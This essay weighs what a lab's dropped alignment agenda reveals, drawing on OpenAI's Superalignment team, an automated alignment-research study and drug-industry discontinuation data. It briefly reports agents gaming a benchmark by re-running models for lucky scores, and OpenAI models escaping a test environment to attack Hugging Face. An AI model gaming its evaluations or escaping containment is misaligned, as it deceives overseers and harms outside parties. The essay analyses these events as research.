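Sometimes outsiders see only that a lab has not done something they expected, and not the decision itself. Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti (2021), in *Negative results in science*, work out what a competitor should conclude from that inaction.

In their model, two firms are considering the same project, which is either good or bad for both. Only the first to invest can earn anything, and only if the project is good. While they wait, each firm gets the results of its own tests for free. A good project never produces a failure, and a bad one produces a failure at a random time, so a single failure proves that the project is bad. A firm that sees one quits, and its rival may or may not notice. A firm that has seen no failure becomes more confident as time passes. Looking only at its own tests, it should put the chance that the project is good at:

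p / (p + (1 − p)e^(−λt))

Here p is the initial chance, t is the elapsed time, and λ is the rate at which bad projects produce failures.

Suppose there are 160 such projects, half of them good, and each firm's tests have had time to expose half of the bad ones. Firm A has seen no failure. That leaves 80 good projects and 40 bad ones, so A's project is 67% likely to be good. Firm B then reaches a date on which it had a 50% chance of investing if its own tests showed no failure, and it doesn't invest.

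B would have invested in half of the 80 good projects, which leaves 40 where A can still go first. B's tests have exposed 20 of the 40 bad projects, and B stays out of all of those. It would have invested in half of the other 20, so 30 bad projects are left. The chance that A's project is good has fallen to 40 in 70, or 57%, although A's own tests are as clean as before. A may be free to go first only because B knows something bad about the project, which Bobtcheff and colleagues call a winner's curse.

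The effect depends on exits being hard to see. If A always noticed when B quit, A would already have ruled out the 20 bad projects that B's tests exposed. A's project would then be 80% likely to be good, and B's failure to invest would not change that. A later version of the model appears in *Information disclosure in preemption races* (Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, 2025). The paper says that drug companies often announce that they have ended a project and tend to drop similar projects when a rival does, whereas scientists rarely know whether others have secretly given up. AI labs are closer to the scientists. A lab's inaction would be suspicious if, for example, it published a promising safety method and then never used it on its own models.

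Some of the model's assumptions fit AI labs much better than others.

| Assumption | Fit with AI labs |
| --- | --- |
| Rivals may not see an exit | Good. Often the papers simply stop. |
| The project is equally good or bad for everyone | Partial. A method that works at one lab will probably work at another, but it may not be worth the staff time at both. |
| Each firm's tests are independent | Partial. Labs run their own experiments, but they read the same papers and hire each other's researchers. |
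| One failure is conclusive | Poor. DeepMind's SAE team found it very hard to tell fundamental problems from fixable ones. |
| Only the first to invest earns anything | Poor. A safety method is still useful to the second lab that adopts it. |
| Testing is free, and no firm quits for unrelated reasons | Poor. Research takes up staff whom the lab may want elsewhere. |

A lab's silence can therefore be evidence against a method, but usually much weaker evidence than in the model. Firm B's inaction counts against the project because B was in a race and should have moved by now. A lab that loses little by being second has less reason to hurry, so outsiders learn less from its delay. Testing is also free in the model, so firms have no sunk costs to keep them from stopping and no running costs to make them stop early. Most importantly, these firms never give up for reasons unrelated to the project's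 quality, so the model assumes premise 2. A real lab may leave a good method unused because nobody had time to build it into the next AI system.

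## Product, staffing and political reasons for dropping an agenda

Labs also end whole agendas for non-evidential reasons, meaning reasons other than a finding about whether the agenda works. There are three main kinds:

- Product reasons. The lab wants the people, money or computing power for something it can release sooner. An experiment on debate might need the same chips as the next chatbot, and the chatbot has a launch date.
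- Staffing reasons. The people who can do the work resign, or managers move them. If only three researchers understand a project and two of them leave, it can end while its results are still improving.
- Political reasons. The agenda loses whoever protected it. The executive who won its budget every quarter falls out with the chief executive, and the money goes to somebody else's project.

Product, staffing and political reasons tend to occur together. An agenda without a powerful sponsor loses the competition for chips, and researchers who can't get chips resign. People close to OpenAI's Superalignment team say roughly this happened to it.

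### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The usual way to align a model was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. This method stops working once people can't tell good answers from bad ones.

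In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), team leaders Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever proposed building a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and using vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. They planned to train it using other AI systems to help people judge tasks too hard to judge alone. They would search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in its internal activity, and deliberately train some misaligned models to confirm that these checks caught them. They aimed to solve the core technical problems in four years, and OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over that period.

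The team lasted about ten months. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that, according to six people familiar with the team, it never got close to 20%. It received far less in the company's quarterly budgets, and when it asked for extra chips between budgets, senior managers routinely refused. One source said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the rest at the end. On the last reading, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it closed the team.

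Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 and published his reasons. OODA Loop reports that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities for some time, until they reached a "breaking point". He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

Five of Kahn's sources backed up Leike's account and said the shortage had got worse after November 2023. That month Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive. The staff rebelled, Altman came back, and Sutskever never returned to work. The sources said nobody else on the team had enough influence to win arguments about its share of the chips. Sutskever formally left days before Leike did, and OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company.

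One source disagreed about the timing and said the team had been short of chips from the start. That account makes the boardroom fight a weaker explanation for the shortage, but it doesn't support failed research as the cause, because the team would have had no results yet when the shortage began.

Replying to Leike, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a change of approach, calling for "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing". Kahn took this to mean much more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on how to make future ones safe. The Information reported that the company also said it had folded the researchers into its wider research organisation. Several safety experts told the publication that keeping the team separate might have been a problem all along, because it can create an us-versus-them dynamic. Fortune (2024) reported that August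 that, after more safety staff had left, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company believed in its "scientific approach to addressing risk".

In these statements, the preference for testing current models comes closest to being a reason that bears on the agenda. It implies some doubt that research on much smarter models is useful yet. But Altman and Brockman cited no result from the team's work, and the same doubt would apply to almost any long-range research.

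Leike had a motive to blame the shortage of chips, since the head of a failing team would probably do the same. But he also took a risk by criticising OpenAI, because its exit agreements allowed it to take back the shares of former staff who did so. Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's shares and was changing the terms. The other sources confirm the shortage, but people who knew the team well may have shared its opinion of itself.

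The team published a paper in December 2023 on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, but a source told Kahn that the lack of computing power had held up the team's more ambitious ideas. If the shortage was real, OpenAI closed the agenda before anyone had tested most of it, and the absence of bigger results is hardly evidence against it.

Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, considered the happier possibility that OpenAI no longer needed the team because it had learned how to make AI safe, or had learned that its models would never be dangerous. Salib, a law professor, rejected this because Leike and Sutskever were outstanding engineers who could have moved to equally prestigious work on making AI more capable, so they had no need to defend an obsolete field. Salib added that people who took AI risk seriously would give up jobs at the leading lab only if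 it had clearly stopped supporting safety work.

That is a decent argument against obsolescence, but it doesn't address the possibility that managers supported safety work in general and thought this agenda unpromising. People who believed in the agenda might resign over that too. Leike also gave up less than Salib supposed, because a rival lab was glad to hire him.

### The automated researcher at Anthropic

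Leike moved to Anthropic. Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, thinks Anthropic has pushed hard towards automating alignment research over the past year. Ngo (2026), in *What just happened?*, expects that Leike, who had advocated this for many years, played a significant part in it.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested the idea in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They cite Leike and Sutskever's 2023 plan in their opening sentence. They chose ten known faults in AI models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and obeying harmful requests disguised by a trick. For each fault they picked a small open model, with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters, that had plenty of room to improve.

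Five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on the fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research and the other agents' results, choose a training method, write it up before seeing how it did, and train the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. The agents could not use a stronger model as a teacher. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks, whose test questions the agents never saw, using this formula:

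fraction of the gap closed = (score − untrained score) / (perfect score − untrained score)

If the untrained model scores 40% and the trained one 70%, the method has closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these fractions, which penalises uneven gains. Closing 64% of the gap on one benchmark and 1% on another gives 8%, while an ordinary average would give about 33%.

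On all ten faults, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the researchers had hidden from the agents. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety research had up to eight hours to propose methods, and produced 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a fair contest. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. In a better-controlled comparison, 30 runs in which an agent started from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which it chose its own direction.

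They also ran a trial closer to the 2023 plan, in which a model had to help align a slightly more capable successor. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had already received some initial alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions, and the Opus model reached an alignment score of 65%. The released version scores 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training.

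A monitor confirmed that agents cheated on 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly by re-running the same model in the hope of a lucky score. None of these methods became a reported result. A bigger worry is that the winning methods may have made the models worse in other ways. Scores for following instructions fell on all ten faults, by about 10 to 12 points on five of them, and the study's check for damage to general abilities was too coarse to reject drops of that size.

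Even so, it is now hard to argue that automating alignment research can't work for faults that a benchmark can measure. The study helps little with the hardest part of the 2023 plan, which was training AI on tasks that people can't judge. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose measurable faults and warn that their results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise.

The results also don't show that OpenAI was wrong to stop in 2024. The agents relied on a model far more capable than any available then, so a reasonable person in 2024 could have thought the agenda was sound but too early.

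### When insiders carry on elsewhere

If a lab drops an agenda because of damning private results, the people who saw those results should be the least likely to continue it, so outsiders can learn something from what they do next. Leike knew the Superalignment team's unpublished work as well as anyone, and he went on to a company where the same idea has done well. OpenAI had also worked on debate, and that research continued elsewhere too.

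Researchers continuing to work on an agenda is weaker evidence for it than it looks, partly because they get attached to their ideas. Suppose a researcher would continue 90% of the time after good results and 80% of the time after bad ones. Continuing then gives a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1 in the agenda's favour. Giving up is stronger evidence, as it is for a heavily committed lab. The researcher would give up 20% of the time after bad results and 10% of the time after good ones, so the likelihood ratio is 2 against the agenda.

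Outsiders also can't tell from who leaves how many of the team still believe in the idea. If 20 members of a team of 25 have privately lost faith in it, they might quietly accept new jobs at the company while the other five resign and continue the work elsewhere. Outsiders would then see five experts carrying on and nobody recanting, just as they would if all 25 still believed in the idea but only five had offers from other labs. In the Superalignment case, the opinions of the 25 or so people whom OpenAI reassigned would be better evidence than Leike's, because they had less reputation at stake.

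Some people leave for reasons that have little to do with the merits of the research. Ngo says he left OpenAI mainly because his team dissolved, and that he could have stayed, but with much less freedom in his research.

The new employer's behaviour can help correct for a researcher's attachment to an agenda. Anthropic had no stake in OpenAI's plan, but it has let people spend time on automated alignment research and given them access to an unreleased version of one of its best models. A company might indulge a famous recruit for a while, but it is less likely to expand work that keeps going badly. This reasoning holds only if Anthropic values the work as alignment research, and Ngo doubts that labs make such decisions on those grounds.

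### Mission Alignment and Preparedness

Outsiders need to know what a team did before they ask why a lab closed it. In early 2026, OpenAI broke up a seven-person group that the news story *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* calls the company's "Alignment team". The story also quotes a job advertisement about getting AI to "robustly follow human intent". Anyone relying on that story would think OpenAI had closed a technical research group.

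Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist* quotes the company's description of the team as "a support function to help employees and the public understand our mission". A company might want to play down a team it has just closed, but this description fits what Platformer found about the team's purpose when Altman announced it in 2024. A group that explains the company's mission has no private experimental results about research agendas such as debate, so its closure can't reveal any.

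Preparedness is a harder case because the team did technical work, assessing catastrophic risks and designing ways to contain them. OpenAI denies having disbanded it at the end of July 2026, and says that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. According to Constantin, nobody appears to have lost a job, but no single team now has a complete overview.

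OpenAI described the reorganisation as streamlining before a stock-market listing, which is a business reason. The same kinds of assessment continue under other managers, so the reorganisation is little evidence that the methods failed.

The timing allows another explanation. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment, reached the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If managers blamed the Preparedness team for this, they reorganised it in response to evidence. OpenAI's statement doesn't suggest that they did, and the evidence would mostly be about how well the company contained its models in practice. But the example shows that a company could easily describe a judgement about a team's work as "streamlining".

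### What labs count as alignment research

Ngo argues that incentives affect agendas long before anyone thinks of dropping them, because they influence what labs call alignment research. His main example is RLHF. Researchers at OpenAI justified it as a first step towards scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI on tasks that people can't easily judge. The work led to InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a model more than 100 times larger that was trained without RLHF.

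The same techniques went into ChatGPT, as did much of the code from WebGPT, a model that could browse the web. One of WebGPT's developers had presented it as an alignment project because looking things up might make models more honest. DeepMind and Anthropic also built chat assistants with RLHF in the name of alignment. The more ambitious oversight methods that should have come next were mostly never developed. Ngo knows of only two principled attempts to develop them at OpenAI, and neither got very far.

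Ngo doesn't think everyone involved was lying. He thinks people can nearly always justify work that brings them money or prestige, because a piece of research might make the future slightly safer in so many ways. If he's right, labs can let an agenda fade once it stops being useful for products, without announcing anything or learning that it doesn't work. An agenda's survival is then also poor evidence that it works. Ngo applies this to automated alignment research, which he considers extremely similar to making models better at AI research in general. Anthropic would want better AI research models anyway, so its enthusiasm for automated alignment research is less reassuring than it first appears.

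The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team disagreed in the comments, arguing that progress on alignment will almost inevitably make AI more commercially valuable because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. The commenter also argued that starting with RLHF was good science. If researchers had gone straight to debate and it had seemed to work, they could not have told whether the debating helped or whether human ratings alone would have done as well. The commenter asked Ngo for a more careful account of the benefits, such as models that write out much of their reasoning in readable language. Ngo replied that most of what had gone better than expected was luck.

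The commenter is right that commercial value doesn't discredit an agenda, and it gives labs another reason to keep a successful one. Ngo's account implies that labs have little reason to keep agendas with no commercial use, even successful ones. The disagreement matters most for long-range work such as Superalignment's, which might eventually have become very valuable to OpenAI but would not have improved its next release.

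A researcher at the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague pointed out that money and status also affect work outside the labs. In early 2023 the group discussed several ways to make language models more capable, including having them reason before answering. It decided not to publish these ideas and continued its theoretical work. It received no credit for this, and it had trouble keeping staff and raising money until its funding improved in 2026.

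The same commenter thinks incentives mostly work by changing what people sincerely believe. If so, the three categories separate evidential from non-evidential reasons too sharply. A lab researcher could honestly report that an agenda looks unpromising, even though they would have thought it more promising at a company that had a use for it.

### Why cuts are not random

Product deadlines, staffing and politics may not fully explain why a lab drops a particular agenda. Labs are always short of chips and skilled people, so these pressures affect every agenda, and managers still have to choose which ones to cut. They tend to cut work that has little to show, because good results help a sponsor defend a budget and give researchers a reason to stay. A reorganisation can therefore be how a lab acts on disappointing results without announcing them. To the extent that managers choose on that basis,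 even a genuine reorganisation is some evidence against the agenda, with a likelihood ratio above 1.

The objection is right about cuts in general but fits Superalignment only moderately well. The managers who refused the team's requests for chips may well have judged that other projects would use the chips better. But the company closed the team within days of its leaders' resignations, and neither Leike nor the company mentioned a review of the team's results.

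Managers can see within months that a method improves the next model, but a team with a four-year plan may have little to show after ten months even if the plan is sound. A lack of results is even weaker evidence against the plan if the same managers withheld chips from the team.

If a company under pressure closes one of several similar teams, somebody has probably compared them, and outsiders can learn from the choice. If it closes a team because the team's leaders have left, it may not have compared that team with any other. OpenAI kept its work on testing current models, so its leaders preferred that work, at least in general, to long-range research. That preference is some evidence that they expected little from Superalignment soon, but not that they had seen the idea of an automated alignment researcher fail.

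## What discontinued drug projects show

Nobody has counted how often frontier labs drop agendas for each kind of reason, so outsiders judging a case like Superalignment have no base rate to start from. Researchers have counted the reasons for dropping drug projects. A drug company spends years on an idea about biology and sees results that outsiders don't. It may then drop the project because of those results, or because it wants the money for something else.

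Drug projects are also unusually easy to follow. *Trials and Terminations* (Krieger 2021) explains that companies have to list trials in public registries, and that they usually reveal the end of a project in a press release, a financial filing or an updated list of drugs in development. Companies test a drug on people in three phases. Phase I mostly checks safety, Phase II is usually the first real test of whether the drug works, and Phase III tests it on many more patients before the company applies for approval.

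ClinicalTrials.gov, a registry run by the US government, also has a field labelled "Why Study Stopped?" for trials that end early. *Terminated Trials in the ClinicalTrials.gov Results Database* (Williams, Tse and colleagues, 2015) describes the field as optional, available since 2007, and limited to 160 characters of free text. That allows only a short explanation, but no AI lab fills in anything comparable.

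### The reasons companies give

Three counts are of whole projects, usually one drug for one disease. For *Reasons for Project Discontinuation in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (2012), Puig-Peiró, Mestre-Ferrandiz and colleagues confidentially surveyed four companies, which had 1,053 projects active between 2005 and 2009 and had dropped 541 of them by the end of 2009. Of the dropped projects, 332 concerned the drug's main intended use, and about 72% of those ended for technical reasons, such as missing a target for safety or efficacy (how well the drug works). Companies ended 20% of the dropped projects because they chose other projects or left a disease area.

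*Phase II failures* (Arrowsmith, 2011) uses public reports of 108 Phase II failures from 2008 to 2010. Of the 87 for which companies gave a reason, 51% were attributed to efficacy, 29% to strategy and 19% to safety. *Failure of Investigational Drugs in Late-Stage Clinical Development* (Hwang and colleagues, 2016) tracks 640 new drugs that entered late-stage trials between 1998 and 2008. Of the 344 that failed, 57% failed for lack of efficacy, 22% for commercial reasons and 17% because of safety concerns.

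Williams and colleagues examined 905 trials that had ended early and had results in the registry. Of these, 21% stopped because of the trial's own data, 68% stopped for other reasons, most often because too few patients joined, and 10% had no stated reason. More recently, in *Exploring scalable assessment methods for terminated trials in ClinicalTrials.gov*, Yerunkar, Carlisle and colleagues (2026) classified 367 terminated trials at German and Californian university hospitals. They attributed 22% of the terminations to scientific reasons and 66% to non-scientific ones.

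Those two results match less closely than they seem to. Yerunkar and colleagues' 22% includes 23 trials that stopped because of evidence from elsewhere, while Williams and colleagues put such trials under "other reasons". The table below uses Williams and colleagues' narrower definition for both.

| Count | What ended | Own results | Business, strategy or funding | Other or no reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
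| Puig-Peiró and colleagues | 332 projects | 72% | 20–25% | The rest |
| Arrowsmith | 87 projects | 70% | 29% | 1% |
| Hwang and colleagues | 344 drugs | 74% | 22% | 5% |
| Williams and colleagues | 905 trials | 21% | 12% | 66% |
| Yerunkar and colleagues | 367 trials | 15% | 4% | 81% |

The first three rows differ from the last two mostly because a project is not the same as a trial. If a company runs a Phase II trial to its planned end, finds that the drug doesn't work and drops it, the project has failed for lack of efficacy. But the registry lists the trial as completed, so it isn't counted among terminated trials. Trials that do stop early have often barely begun. In Williams and colleagues' sample, the median trial had planned for 94 patients and enrolled 21.

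An alignment agenda is more like a drug project than a trial, so the figure of roughly 70% is the closer comparison. That figure alone doesn't give a likelihood ratio, which also depends on how often companies drop drugs that would have worked. The trial counts are a better guide for someone who hears only that a lab has cancelled one experiment.

How common each reason is also depends on how far the work had got. According to *General characteristics and reasons for the discontinuation of drug clinical trials*, commercial or strategic decisions ended 40.4% of the discontinued trials in mainland China that had not enrolled anyone, but only 19.1% of those that had. Reasons to do with the drug itself accounted for 15.7% of the first group and 46.3% of the second, as expected, since a trial without patients produces no results that could count against the drug.

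The reasons for stopping a trial also vary with its funder. *The global landscape of pediatric monoclonal antibody (mAb) clinical trials* reports that industry-funded trials of these drugs in children stopped about equally often for scientific (20 trials), strategic (19) and logistical (18) reasons. Among trials with other funders, 39 stopped for logistical reasons and 9 for scientific ones. A frontier lab is more like the companies, which can make money from many other projects.

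Newer project counts mostly agree with the older ones. Shih (2018) reports that lack of efficacy consistently caused about 50–60% of Phase II and III failures between 2008 and 2015, and Harrison (2016), in *Phase II and phase III failures*, puts the share at about half for 2013 to 2015. Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026) synthesize published counts going back to 1963 in *Need for NAMs* and attribute 77% of clinical failures to biology. Some of these researchers work for groups that campaign against animal testing, and a high figure helps their argument that animal tests predict human results poorly. But they count undisclosed reasons as non-biological, which lowers the figure.

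Even a biological failure doesn't always count against the idea behind a drug. Krieger cites a review of AstraZeneca projects in which about half of the safety failures in people came from the drug's intended target, the molecule it was designed to act on. The rest came from effects unrelated to that target, which a different compound with the same target might avoid.

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

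All these counts rely on what companies say, and a company with a disappointing drug may prefer to talk about strategy. In Arrowsmith's count, 16 of the 25 projects dropped for strategic reasons had targets that other research had already validated, as did 17 of the 21 projects with no stated reason. Arrowsmith suspected that some of these drugs had shown no advantage over more advanced rivals. If so, "strategic" was true but incomplete, because the company had also learned something about its drug, though this was not evidence against the target.

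Razuvayevskaya, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage*, tested stated reasons on a much larger scale. They trained a language model to sort the reasons given for 28,561 stopped trials, then checked whether genetic evidence supported the idea behind each trial. For example, if people with a weakened version of a gene rarely get a disease, a drug that blocks the gene's product might help treat it. Drugs with this kind of support succeed more often, so genetic evidence is a rough way to check whether an idea is right without relying on the company's explanation.

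As expected, trials that stopped for lack of efficacy, or because success had become unlikely, were less likely than other trials to have genetic support (odds ratio 0.61). If the odds of support were 25 to 100 among the other trials, they would be about 15 to 100 among these. More surprisingly, trials that stopped for business reasons or for lack of patients were also less likely to have support, though trials that stopped because of COVID-19 were not.

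The pandemic interrupted trials of good and bad ideas alike, so the trials stopped by COVID-19 are a baseline for stoppages unrelated to merit. If business decisions were also unrelated to merit, the trials they ended should resemble that baseline, but they differ from it. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues infer that some trials stop because people have lost confidence in the idea, whatever reason they report. This is fairly good evidence that managers under pressure tend to cut the weaker work.

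Part of the pattern has less suspicious explanations. Doctors may hesitate to put patients into a trial of an unconvincing drug, in which case a company can honestly report "too few patients" even though the shortage reflects the drug's prospects. The language model also made mistakes. It scored 0.91 out of 1 in the main accuracy test but only 0.70 to 0.83 on fresh examples, and any efficacy failures it filed under "business" would make the business group look worse. Weak genetic support also doesn't show that a company had private evidence. Much of the genetic evidence is public, so an outsider who had already looked it up would learn less from the company's decision.

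Low enrollment is a simpler but nearly useless sign that a trial's stated reason for stopping hides recruitment trouble, because a trial that stops early will usually be short of patients, whatever stopped it. *Trends and Predictors of Premature Termination of Cardiovascular Trials* compares stated reasons with patient numbers in 2,202 trials. Of the 262 trials whose stated reason was a sponsor or business decision, 66% had enrolled fewer than 80% of the patients they planned for, compared with 71% of all the trials and 62% of those whose stated reason was futility.

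*Competition and Attrition in Drug Development* (Khmelnitskaya, 2021) models when a company would drop a drug, given its trial results, the company's competitors and the disease it treats, rather than relying on stated reasons. It estimates that strategic exits make up 8.4% of all attrition on average, and as much as 35% for some diseases. The average is well below the 20–29% that companies attribute to business reasons in the project counts. The gap may exist because some exits attributed to business reasons were really due to problems with the drug, as the genetic study suggests. But the model covers a different set of drugs and uses its own definition of a strategic exit, so the gap is weak evidence of this.

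Outsiders could settle some of this if they had the results, but companies publish least often when they cite commercial reasons. In Hwang and colleagues' sample, late-stage results appeared in journals for 40% of the failed drugs overall, but for only 8% (6 of 74) of those that failed for commercial reasons, compared with about half of the rest. Williams and colleagues found a similar difference among trials. Of those that stopped because of their own data, 46% were published in a journal, compared with 14% of those that stopped for other reasons. Part of the difference has an innocent explanation, since a trial with a handful of patients has little to report, but this explanation is weaker for drugs that had reached late-stage trials.

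Companies sometimes give no reason for dropping a drug. *Computational integration and meta-analysis of abandoned cardio-(vascular/renal/metabolic) therapeutics discontinued during clinical trials* lists 92 dropped drugs, and company reports gave no reason for 52 of them. Asking for the reason doesn't help much. For *Analysis of the discontinuation and nonpublication of neurooncological randomized clinical trials*, researchers wrote to trial authors about 24 discontinued trials with no recorded reason, and only two authors gave one.

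### How rival companies react

Drug companies face the same problem as outsiders watching an AI lab. When a rival drops a project, they have to decide what that means for their own, with a lot of money at stake. Krieger studied how they respond, using 10,639 projects that were in Phase II between 1997 and 2014.

Krieger sorted rivals by market (the disease) and by technology (the target and what the drug does to it). When a company ended a project in Phase II or III, Krieger followed related projects over the next two quarters and compared them with projects of the same age, for the same disease, whose owners had not received such news.

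| What the rival's dropped project shared | Change in the rate at which companies ended their own projects |
| --- | --- |
| Technology, in any market | Up 23% |
| Technology and market | More than doubled |
| Technology only | Up 18% |
| Market only | No change on average |

When a company abandoned a drug project, rivals using the same technology became more likely to quit theirs. The exit left more of the market to them, so they must have taken it as a warning about the science. The exit of a company with a different technology gave them no such warning, and made them less likely to quit where there were few competitors.

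In spring 2018, Incyte announced the failure of its cancer drug, which blocked an enzyme called IDO. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of its own IDO drug, citing the failure of Incyte's drug. Bristol-Myers closed three trials of another IDO drug, which it had acquired in a $1.25 billion deal.

Related drugs might also fail at about the same time without companies learning from each other. In that case, one might expect companies to start ending related projects more often even before a rival's announcement. In one of several checks for this, Krieger found no such increase in the three quarters before the announcement.

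The reaction was large relative to the usual rate of ending projects, but most projects continued. In an average quarter, companies ended about 1.2% of their Phase II projects. Doubling that rate gives roughly 2.5% a quarter, so about 19 in 20 projects would survive the half-year after the most worrying kind of news. Companies with projects in final-stage trials reacted less, presumably because they had more results of their own. This suggests that an academic group with years of its own data on a method should give less weight to a lab's exit than a student who has only read the papers.

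For a lab that uses SAEs to look for deception, the closest equivalent would be a rival that stops using SAEs to look for deception. A rival that gives up on debate is more like a company that drops a drug aimed at the same market but based on a different technology, and Krieger's results give no reason to treat that as strong evidence against SAEs.

Two things limit what this evidence shows about AI. Drug companies often announce results along with the decision to end a project, so their rivals may have been reacting to the results. And Krieger measured what companies did, which doesn't show that they were right, because some of the projects they ended might have worked.

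### Pfizer and GLP-1

Pfizer abandoned GLP-1 research even though the drug worked. In the late 1980s the trade publication Pink Sheet reported that Pfizer would put $30 million over five years into a diabetes venture called Metabolic Biosystems. The venture, co-founded by Jeffrey Flier of Harvard Medical School, developed a GLP-1 compound. Pfizer-sponsored trials in people showed that it lowered blood sugar and slowed stomach emptying. Pfizer pulled out in 1991, and the venture folded.

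In *Ozempic Sat Unused for Decades*, Bylund quotes Flier's account of what happened, which was published in the journal *Perspectives in Biology and Medicine*. Flier was told that Pfizer's senior leaders had concluded there would never be another injectable treatment for diabetes besides insulin. Why they thought so "was never explained". Flier was dumbfounded because the early results had been convincing.

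If Flier is right, Pfizer left for a product reason, and its forecast was badly wrong. Novo Nordisk took over the licence in 1992 and later developed semaglutide, which it sells as the injections Ozempic and Wegovy. More than thirty years after leaving, Pfizer bought the startup Metsera for up to $10 billion to get its experimental obesity drugs, Silverman reports in *Pfizer wraps up $10bn deal for Imperial obesity drug candidates*.

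Pfizer's exit looks less foolish on a shorter timescale. *The discovery and development of GLP-1 based drugs* explains that half of the natural GLP-1 in the blood disappears within one to two minutes, so early researchers had to give it by continuous infusion. Nausea and vomiting in early trials of GLP-1 drugs then nearly ended their development, according to *For Weight Loss*. American regulators approved the first one, exenatide, only in April 2005, and it came from a substance other researchers had found in lizard venom. An outsider in 1991 could have correctly inferred from Pfizer's exit that no GLP-1 drug would arrive within ten years. Inferring that the biology was wrong would have been a mistake, because GLP-1 drugs later became one of the most successful drug classes ever.

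This is one participant's memory of events decades earlier. Flier had helped found the venture, so he had reason to think well of it, and Pfizer's leaders might remember the decision differently. People also tell the story because what Pfizer abandoned turned out to work. Few write essays about abandoned drugs that would have failed anyway, though there must be many, since Arrowsmith puts the success rate for new projects in Phase II at 18% in 2008–2009. The case shows that a well-informed company can abandon something that works, but not how often that happens.

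### No endpoints, registry or regulator

Before a drug trial begins, its organisers name a primary endpoint, the measurement that will decide whether the drug has worked. Alignment agendas seldom have one. Google DeepMind's team, for example, had said that it wanted to scale up SAEs and understand them better, but that goal didn't specify what result would count as success. Without such a criterion, two labs can disagree about whether the same results show that a method has failed, so "it didn't work" is a much vaguer statement from an AI lab than from a drug company.

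There is no registry of AI labs' research agendas. Outsiders don't know how many the labs have started, so they can't work out what share the labs drop, let alone why. Even with a registry, agendas that ended quietly would be hard to count. Among the Phase II drug projects that Krieger could follow to an outcome or for a full eight years, companies officially ended 37% and moved 20% into Phase III. The remaining 43% were still listed as in Phase II, and many of these were what Krieger calls zombies, with no reported development for long periods.

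The lack of a regulator is probably the main reason to expect the share of agendas abandoned because of their results to be lower than the 70% for drugs. A drug company can't sell a new drug until it has convinced a regulator that the drug is safe and works, so bad results can prevent the company from selling it. No regulator makes a lab prove that an alignment method works before it releases a model, so the lab can keep using a method with poor results, or drop one with good results and release the model anyway.

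## Calculating the weight of a lab's decision

Nobody has measured how often labs drop agendas that work, or how often they drop agendas that don't, so the numbers in the model below are illustrative. They show which assumptions matter and roughly how much.

### The model

Suppose an agenda is either good, meaning that it would work, or bad. Two things can make a lab stop:

- Private evidence. The lab sees results that persuade it to give up. This happens with 50% of bad agendas and, because results can mislead, with 10% of good ones.
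- A non-evidential reason, such as a reorganisation or a resignation. This ends any agenda with probability n, whether the agenda is good or bad and whatever its results.

Either is enough by itself, so an agenda survives only if it escapes both:

chance of stopping = 1 − (1 − e)(1 − n)

Here e is the chance that private evidence makes the lab stop, which is 0.5 for a bad agenda and 0.1 for a good one. Statisticians call this kind of model a "noisy OR". *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (2013) gives the general formula for any number of causes that work independently, and suggests adding a base rate for unlisted causes. In this model n is such a base rate, because it combines product deadlines, staff departures and boardroom fights.

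Suppose a lab has 100 bad agendas and 100 good ones, and n is 0.3. It drops 50 of the bad agendas because of private evidence and 30% of the other 50 for non-evidential reasons, for a total of 65. It drops 10 of the good agendas because of private evidence and 30% of the other 90 for non-evidential reasons, for a total of 37. The likelihood ratio against a dropped agenda is 65/37, or about 1.8. Someone who gave the agenda a 50% chance of being good should now give it a 37 in 102 chance, or about 36%.

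| n | Bad agendas dropped | Good agendas dropped | Ratio against the agenda | Chance it is good, from 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 5 | 17% |
| 0.05 | 52.5% | 14.5% | 3.6 | 22% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 37% | 1.8 | 36% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 64% | 1.25 | 44% |

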